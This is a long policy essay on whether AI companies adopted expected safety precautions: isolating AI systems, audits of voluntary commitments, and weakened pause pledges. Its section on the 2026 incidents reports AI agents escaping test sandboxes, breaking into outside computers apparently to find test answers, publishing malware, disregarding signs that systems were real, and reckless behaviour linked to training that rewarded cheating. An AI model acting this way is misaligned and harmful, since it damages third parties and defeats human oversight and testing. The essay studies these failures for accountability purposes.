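The clearest finding is that players copied each other. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80 to 90 per cent, which would turn an even chance into about 65 per cent. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but this only just reached statistical significance. In another version, the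 effect was smaller and not significant. When the leader had just gained ground by choosing Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, a larger lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much difference competition makes. Older experiments on contests, which the paper reviews, provide a little evidence on this. In those, people often took bigger risks when doing so improved their standing, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took nearly everything. All of these results fit the formal race models, but in those models a disaster also ruins the loser. In the experiment a winner's setback did not harm the rival, so the results don't show how people race when they endanger each other or the public.

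### From players to companies

The players in the two shared-fund games risked money that the researchers had just given them. A company with billions at stake has much more reason to study a danger, but also much more to gain by explaining it away. Using students is less of a problem for the near-miss experiments than it seems, because people who worked for NASA misjudged the manager too. It is more of a problem for the race experiment, because nobody has shown that a person choosing between two buttons behaves like a firm with engineers, lawyers and a board.

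Experimenters also tell players the probabilities of the possible thresholds, or at least their range, whereas companies and their critics argue about both. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments that withheld the probabilities. Some found that groups did worse without them, and others found no clear difference. These games also leave out diffusion speed, because nothing in them spreads and delaying a precaution never makes it more expensive.

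The experiments' most serious omission is outside enforcement. No player could sue, inspect a rival or refuse a licence, whereas molecular biologists in the 1970s had to satisfy an agency that controlled their grants. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that a treaty can restore the incentive to cooperate that an uncertain threshold removes. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was worthwhile as long as most others joined. A treaty on oil pollution from tankers relied on technical standards that benefited each country more as more countries adopted them.

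Having some people decide for others does not necessarily make a group more careful. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had groups elect representatives to play the shared-fund game for them and vote again after each game. Voters tended to favour representatives who held back their own group's money and left other groups to make up the shortfall.

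## Keeping AI systems off the internet: an expected precaution that was skipped

Around 2010, many people who thought about advanced AI expected its developers to study it first on computers with no connection to the outside world, a precaution called "boxing" the AI. The companies that later built powerful models connected them to the internet instead. Unlike the molecular biologists of the 1970s, these companies did not depend on an agency that could stop their work, so they could decide whether to take the precaution.

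### Who expected isolation

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the idea in a 2010 essay on the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines begin designing ever more intelligent machines. He suggested running early systems of this kind inside simulated worlds, so that people could study their behavior before letting them act in the real one. But he noted that people can learn nothing from a perfectly sealed system, and that any information that does come out may influence the people who read it.

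In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions. These included physical isolation. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an AI that was free to act, but that an Oracle would still be dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, describe the debate of that time in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sceptics used to tell them that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that a fully boxed AI would be "safe but useless". If developers buried its computers in a dozen metres of concrete, for example, it could not cure cancer. They also argued that if the AI could talk to only one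 person, and she built its inventions without fully understanding them, it would in effect be acting through her.

Yudkowsky also once bet that he could play an AI in a private chat and persuade another person to let him out of the box, and he won. This shows that a determined person can change someone's mind, but it is weak evidence about AI.

These are arguments that a box would fail, not predictions that companies wouldn't use one. The independent writer Gwern Branwen came closer to predicting that in a 2016 essay, arguing that AIs able to act would beat AIs that only give answers because they would be more capable and worth more money.

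The best-known complaint that companies had skipped isolation is by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, listed four things not to do with powerful AI:

- teach it to code
- connect it to the internet
- give it a public API, which is a way for other people's software to use the model
- start an arms race.

Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all four rules. But he drew up the list himself in April 2023, as a summary of "conventional past wisdom", after companies had already done what the rules forbid. The essays of 2010 and 2012 are better evidence of what people thought beforehand, but academics with no power over any developer wrote them. The lifeboat proposal of 1886, by contrast, came from officials whom the regulator had asked for advice. Isolation as a general rule for AI companies hardly got past the first stage,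 proposal.

### From a research browser to agents

In December 2021, OpenAI took an early and much-discussed step toward connecting AI systems to the internet with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and following links. OpenAI acknowledged that even this limited access could have side effects, but judged the model far too weak to exploit them dangerously. It added that the risk would grow as models became more capable.

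In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, that searched the web through Bing. The following month OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let it browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, such as shopping sites. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites by clicking and typing like a person. By 2026, agents were in general use.

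Some commentators defended the plugins, arguing that they added little risk because OpenAI was already selling access to its models through an API, and any competent programmer could connect one to the internet. Critics replied that OpenAI had trained the model to use these tools well, which outsiders could not do. Both points seem right. By 2023, isolating the models would have meant closing the API too and giving up much of OpenAI's business.

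### Why developers connected their models

The simplest explanation is that isolation would have removed most of the product's value. A chatbot that can look things up gives more accurate and up-to-date answers, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that can read a customer's email and search the web is more profitable. Customers notice the benefits of internet access immediately, so Rogers's theory of preventive innovations would predict that isolation would not be adopted.

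The value lost by disconnecting a model is a good explanation for why developers kept their products online, but a poor one for why they didn't isolate their tests. Most tests of a model's hacking skills can run offline, so little would have been lost by isolating them. Yet until the summer of 2026, companies did not reliably make sure that such tests were offline, even when they meant them to be.

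Another explanation is rivalry. Tegmark blames commercial and geopolitical pressure and writes that "no player can pause alone". The dates partly support this, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Google released new chatbots or chatbot features within a few weeks of each other in early 2023. But OpenAI built WebGPT a year before ChatGPT created a mass market for chatbots, and a monopolist would also have wanted a chatbot that could look things up. Rivalry probably affected when companies connected their models to the internet more than whether they did.

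The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also let models use the internet during its tests of hacking skills. This was its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute sells no products and has no commercial rivals, so neither profit nor competition can directly explain that choice.

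The institute's choice is easier to understand if people had become used to models that were connected to the internet and did no harm. In 2021 OpenAI had openly relied on its model being weak, which was a reasonable judgement about GPT-3. But that judgement, like the Board of Trade's lifeboat table, was bound to go out of date, and somebody had to notice when it did.

Some writers on AI safety forums blame their own side for this. They say Yudkowsky persuaded most safety advocates that isolation could not contain a superintelligence, so the advocates stopped asking for it and concentrated on giving AI the right goals. According to these writers, developers who connected their models to the internet then faced almost no organised objection. Other forum members dispute this history and say many researchers still thought isolation was worth doing to gain some months or years.

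The forum writers may well be right that advocates gave up too easily, since isolation that would fail against a superintelligence can still stop a weaker system. It is much less clear that a campaign for isolation would have worked. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and Tegmark wrote a month later that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had agreed to it. A pause is a bigger request than isolation, but taking ChatGPT offline would also have been expensive.

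### Whether the precaution was due yet

One could object that developers did not skip a precaution in 2021 or 2023. Chalmers and the Oracle AI paper were discussing machines at least as intelligent as people, and GPT-3 was far less intelligent than that. If isolation was meant for far more capable systems, developers were not at fault for leaving it out of WebGPT.

This is convincing for 2021 and fairly convincing for 2023, when chatbots with plugins were still clumsy. Its weakness is that nobody had agreed how capable a model must be before isolation should begin. Connecting each new model seemed to add little to the risk already taken with the previous one, so no single step seemed to matter much, as with the unknown thresholds in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. By the time models could break into real computer systems, customers already relied on models with internet access, as Collingridge's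 dilemma predicts.

The objection also assumes that the danger comes only from a superintelligence that wants to escape, but the models that caused trouble in 2026 were apparently just trying to pass a test.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped a supposedly sealed environment during a cybersecurity test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days the agent broke into several outside computers on its way into Hugging Face, an AI software company, apparently looking for the test answers.

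The disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. A week later it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. One model published malicious software that was installed on 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). Another scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

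According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, which staff found in August, seven months after it happened. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

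On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

| Tests | Was the model meant to be online? | How it came to be online |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | No | It got out of a sealed environment |
| An outside partner's tests of Claude | No | A configuration mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude | Yes | The institute allowed it |

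Only the institute had decided against isolation. OpenAI and Anthropic's partner both intended to isolate their models but failed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The heads of two security companies made a similar criticism in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, and one called the incidents "preventable security mistakes". They have an interest in selling better security, but Anthropic largely agrees with them on this point.

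In the outside partner's tests, Claude was also told, falsely, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic, Claude then tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems it had reached were real. The false assurance may therefore have been worse than no assurance. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it cannot.

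Anthropic also found what it calls recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It suspects that training on tasks that rewarded cheating was part of the cause. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for the real incidents.

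All the models in these tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that companies put on their released products. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent would do such things. But they are strong evidence that tests should be isolated, because testers remove those safeguards on purpose and then run the same test hundreds or thousands of times.

### Taking the tests offline

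By the end of August, Anthropic had made isolation the default for cybersecurity tests, both its own and those that partners run on unreleased models. Testers must check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and the company considers exceptions case by case. It had the means to do this earlier. Since April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and other work, and had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic admits that this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

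The effort that began in April had focused on Anthropic's own systems, including those that hold its models and its customers' data. The tests it missed mainly endangered third parties. The theory of external costs would predict this pattern, but an oversight would explain it just as well.

In October Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic cut off access even though it considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and said they had done minimal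 harm.

The milder incidents led to a broader restriction, probably because they showed that the problem extended beyond cybersecurity tests, which were already offline by default.

Part of the original idea was adopted, but late and only after harm had occurred. Sixteen years after Chalmers's essay, one company, Anthropic, had taken its internal tests offline, and the UK AI Security Institute had stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Studying a model in isolation before release is close to what Chalmers had in mind. Anthropic did not adopt the separate precaution of keeping the finished product offline. Its rules for testers do not apply to customers who use its released models with their normal safeguards.

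Companies have turned to monitoring for systems that remain connected. OpenAI introduced tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Monitoring is much easier for a company to accept because it preserves the value of the connection, but it allows some harm to happen if the alert comes too late. Both companies have paused or slowed some of their work, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

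A steamboat explosion was obvious to anyone nearby, but the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intrusions. The public learned of them because OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, which prompted Anthropic to search its records and publish what it found. Unlike the near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, these incidents led to more caution, perhaps because the companies had publicly announced them as failures. A developer that never searched its own records would have had no such warning.

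According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), Anthropic presented the October suspension as temporary, to last until it could guarantee control of its agents. No report that the suspension had ended seems to have appeared by early December, eight weeks later. That is weak evidence that it has lasted, because a company can reconnect its internal tests without telling anyone. Anthropic's earlier pauses were short. By 31 August, it had restarted its cybersecurity tests and most of the paused training, after judging its new precautions adequate.

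METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the earlier incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. But METR has no power to keep a test offline, so Anthropic decides how long the suspension lasts.

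## Audits of what AI companies promised

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that its tests stay offline, as they do for most of what AI companies have promised since 2023. Several groups have audited these promises, mainly by looking for public evidence that the companies kept them. A survey from the spring of 2023 lists precautions that people asked for in advance, which makes the audit results easier to judge.

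### What experts wanted in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do about its risks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded, including 25 who worked at such companies. They rated each of 50 practices on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with a practice and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. For seven practices, 50 of the 51 agreed:

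- assessing a model's risks before releasing it
- testing it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning audits by third parties
- hiring outsiders to try to make it misbehave, which is called red teaming
- restricting how people can use it
- monitoring how they do use it
- reviewing research for possible harm before publishing it.

Support for more drastic steps was only slightly weaker. Forty-seven of the 51 specialists thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and 41 thought companies should contain such models, for example by boxing them. The survey took place in the same spring that OpenAI was connecting ChatGPT to the web, although it asked about isolating dangerous models, not the chatbots of the day. The only practice without majority support was telling rival companies before releasing a powerful model.

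Respondents from the companies agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. If companies later left these practices out, it was probably not because their staff had never heard of them. Company respondents agreed less than others with pausing (1.4 against 1.9), but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

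Respondents could agree with the survey's statements without committing to anything. The statements included no deadlines or prices and did not define "sufficiently dangerous". Schuett and colleagues suspect that this abstract wording raised the level of agreement. They also chose respondents with a record of work on AGI safety, and probably favoured people they knew. The list is therefore a good guide to what safety specialists expected, but not to what the whole field would have accepted.

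Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop on what hindered such practices. Participants cited gaps in knowledge, such as the lack of agreed ways to judge a test for dangerous capabilities, as well as problems with incentives. A company might accept lower profits for more safety only if its rivals did too, or might race because it thought a less responsible company would otherwise develop the technology first. Competition law might forbid rivals to cooperate, and a company that disclosed a risk might have that disclosure used against it in court.

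### The White House commitments

The first big set of promises came in July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as red teaming, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

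OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 77 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent overall, 69 per cent for the seven original signatories and 45 per cent for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case a high score does not show that the promise changed what a company did.

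Every company reported what its models could do, which is similar to advertising, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, yet 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. The paper gives the average score as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it describes average out to the lower figure.

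The highest score, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because companies that made no such products passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

This audit's main weakness is that a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence for just one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. But secrecy can't fully explain the zeros, since for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to pass.

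The commitments were also worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would break them. For example, companies promised to advance safety research, which almost any published paper would satisfy. The White House did not create any way to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with a similar gap, and its results were similarly uneven.

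### What the safety frameworks say

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they would respond to dangerous capabilities. Twelve companies wrote one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 per cent, and scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

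These scores look very low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, if it copied whichever existing framework was best on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
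| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

The top and bottom rows show different problems. Companies know how to organise decisions and checks, because other industries have done it for years, but only some AI companies have adopted these safeguards. Methods for measuring the risks of AI are still being designed, since even the best parts of all twelve frameworks combined score only 28 per cent.

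Only Anthropic had an executive whose job resembled that of a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Cost is a poor excuse for this gap in the top row, because a company that spends billions on computers can afford a risk officer and a few auditors. A more likely obstacle is that they might say no. Meta has since given a director responsibility for risk assessments, but that director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who also approves releases.

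Many of the promises are also hard to break because they commit companies to little. Companies often write in their frameworks that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate". Every framework scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk the company would accept. An outsider who doesn't know the limit can't tell when a company has exceeded it.

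Stelling and colleagues graded documents, which can make a company look more or less careful than it is. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, while a careless one could score well by copying the best paragraphs from other companies' frameworks. A company could also raise its grade by promising more, whether or not it kept those promises.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

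The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as bug bounties, whistleblower protections and external testing, and sent them a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the overall score is the average of the six.

| Company | Overall score (4.3 is an A+) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
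|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Mistral, the French company in last place, had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework of its own. The promise to publish one is among the few that anyone can check by looking at a website.

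According to the reviewers, no company, including the leaders, had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

These grades depend heavily on judgement. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, their individual grades are confidential, and some did not grade every area. The institute is also not neutral. Tegmark, who complained in 2023 that companies had broken every rule, is one of its founders, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A company can reasonably lose marks for skipping a safety test, but it is less clear that it should lose them for disagreeing with that call.

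The institute relied mostly on public evidence and says it could not verify what companies told it. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades leave out the break-ins during safety tests that companies disclosed later that summer. The order of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades. Among the companies covered by both this audit and the White House audit, the same three led in each, although the audits used different methods.

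### Findings that got no public answer

Third-party testing was among the most popular ideas in the 2023 survey, but it only protects people if someone acts on the results. Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined whether anyone does in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 findings about advanced models. Of these, 211 reflected badly on an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of the companies' own frameworks. The researchers judged 179 of those 211 to involve significant risk.

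For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and said that the finding had prompted it.

This definition is demanding, and a company that said nothing may still have fixed the problem in its next model without crediting the report. It may have stayed silent because describing the fix might help an attacker find other holes, or because lawyers advised against admitting that the problem existed, as people at the 2023 workshop feared. From these figures alone, companies could have acted on anywhere from 14 per cent of the findings to all of them.

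That range is too wide to be very reassuring. The NTSB's record of replies to its recommendations makes inaction visible, even though it doesn't guarantee action. Nobody keeps such a record for AI unless researchers reconstruct one afterwards. Policymakers took up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

Outside testing is also more limited than it looks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The companies had done 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some took money from developers they helped to evaluate. That gives them a reason to be lenient, as New York's garages had, although they also need a reputation for honesty to sell their work.

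Chinese developers publish even less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. The companies may have run tests in private.

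Access for outsiders has begun to improve. In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a developer's internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Embedded assessors get much the same access as employees, usually in the company's offices, so they can examine how the company uses its models as well as how the models behave. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many people question the evaluators' independence and the quality of the science.

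The scientific doubts may be harder to resolve. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an auditor with full access would face the problem that a model may do well on a test of good behaviour because training taught it to pass the test.

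### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most closely watched promise was Anthropic's commitment to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

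Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. It instead includes safety recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own work, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more open.

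Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would fall behind. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, adds that Anthropic had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it never did. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

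Gan's race model supports this argument, but Fudenberg and Koh's suggests that a leader can gain from slowing down alone if racing is dangerous enough. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore stronger for a company in the middle of the pack than for one in the lead. It also assumes that the company is one of the responsible ones, a claim every competitor can make about itself.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that the policy had always allowed revisions and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic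 Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

The defence is right about the wording, since a company does not break a policy by changing it if the policy says it may change. But the critics have the better case about the promise's purpose. A commitment to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to revise it. If the company can revise it on its own authority, the commitment gives little protection.

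Revising rules quickly can be justified, as it was when NIH loosened its DNA rules within a few years. But NIH did not profit from the experiments, whereas Anthropic makes money from the models its policy restricts. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that by the second of these, the company could justify going ahead partly by comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. If that comparison played a major part in a decision, the board and a separate trust that helps choose board members had to approve.

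### Other companies' pauses

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened their pause commitments or made them ineffective. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other developers' systems. It may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, it publicly announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers'. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

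One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic probably did not start the trend, because OpenAI's clause is ten months older than version 3.0. More plausibly, each company's exception made the next one easier to defend. Companies that measure themselves against one another can lower their standards together without any falling behind the rest.

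In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them meant a joint pause with other well-funded companies in several countries, including China, on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who didn't know where the danger began also pledged generously, but most then contributed less than they had pledged.

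Even without the pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the break-ins of 2026, without waiting for an international agreement. An accident at their own company influenced them more than a threshold they had written in advance.

### The dispute over OpenAI's internal safeguards

A promise can also fail because people disagree about what it means. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and lists safeguards for each. The safeguards for models rated High include protection against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

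In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as having "High" hacking capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of using and releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its safety framework promised. OpenAI denied breaking its commitments, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

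Either reading is possible. The list supports the critics, because it attaches misalignment safeguards to the High level. OpenAI can answer that the framework ties safeguards to particular risks, and that a model that is good at hacking isn't necessarily likely to act on its own. However, OpenAI could have followed the stricter reading until it clarified the ambiguous text, and it chose the looser one. The dispute could have legal consequences, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues observe that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

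The same weakness appears in how companies test the models they use themselves. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use. It said that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. In 2023, 28 of the 36 experts who rated the idea thought that companies should treat internal use much like a public release.

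### Releases that companies held back

Companies have sometimes taken precautions that cost them money. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

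Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds.

Anthropic may deserve only limited credit for restricting the model, since keeping a model from the public is a good way to advertise its power, and the selected organisations included potential customers. Epoch AI, a research group, later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to find them. Still, a company worried only about its rivals would have sold the model to everyone at once. If being ahead of the trend also meant being ahead of its rivals, Anthropic could take more care,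 like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model. A month earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the danger was known to be real and the public was watching. People were using Astra widely by the autumn, which suggests the delay did OpenAI little harm.

In both cases the company had one finished model and a danger it could demonstrate, and it could end the delay whenever it liked. A promise to pause at some future level of capability has none of these advantages. When a company makes such a promise, nobody knows how long the pause would last or how much business the company would lose.

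### Which promises companies kept

The 2023 survey makes it possible to compare what specialists expected with what the leading companies were doing three years later.

| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | Leading companies by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 98% | Mostly done |
| Restrict how people use powerful models | 98% | Done for some releases, at a cost |
| Commission third-party audits | 98% | Outside tests common, independent audits rare |
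| Report accidents and near misses | 96% | Some serious incidents disclosed |
| Pause if dangerous capabilities appear | 92% | Commitments weakened at four companies |
| Contain dangerous models | 80% | Begun for tests, after harm |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 79% | Rare |
| Treat internal use like a release | 78% | Partly done |

Expert support for a practice predicts little about how fully AI companies carry it out. Three practices had the support of 98 per cent of experts, but companies have carried them out to very different degrees. Who would control the result is a better predictor. Companies have mostly done what their own staff could do before a release, such as testing models and publishing reports. They have been much slower to give anyone else, or even a senior colleague, the power to stop them.

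Competition best explains the weakened pause commitments, and Anthropic itself gives it as a reason. It doesn't explain the shortage of risk officers and internal auditors, who would hardly slow a company down unless they found something wrong. It is also a weak explanation for why companies don't answer outside findings, because a short public reply takes little effort. Fear of lawsuits and a preference for keeping decisions in-house better explain those omissions.

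The companies' size and attention to safety also matter. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, took the top six places in the White House audit, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other ten. They did better even though they were competing hardest to build the most capable models, so competition alone doesn't explain how well companies kept their promises. They also had the most staff to write public documents and the most officials and journalists watching them, both of which help a company score well in an audit of public evidence.

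## AI safeguards now required or proposed, judged by the predictors

By December 2026 several American states and the European Union had turned some of the AI companies' voluntary promises into law. Most of these laws require developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report serious accidents. None limits how capable a model may be.

### American state laws

California passed the first such law in the United States, on its second attempt. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, followed it a year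 later with SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter described as a weaker sequel. Newsom signed it, and it took effect in January 2026.

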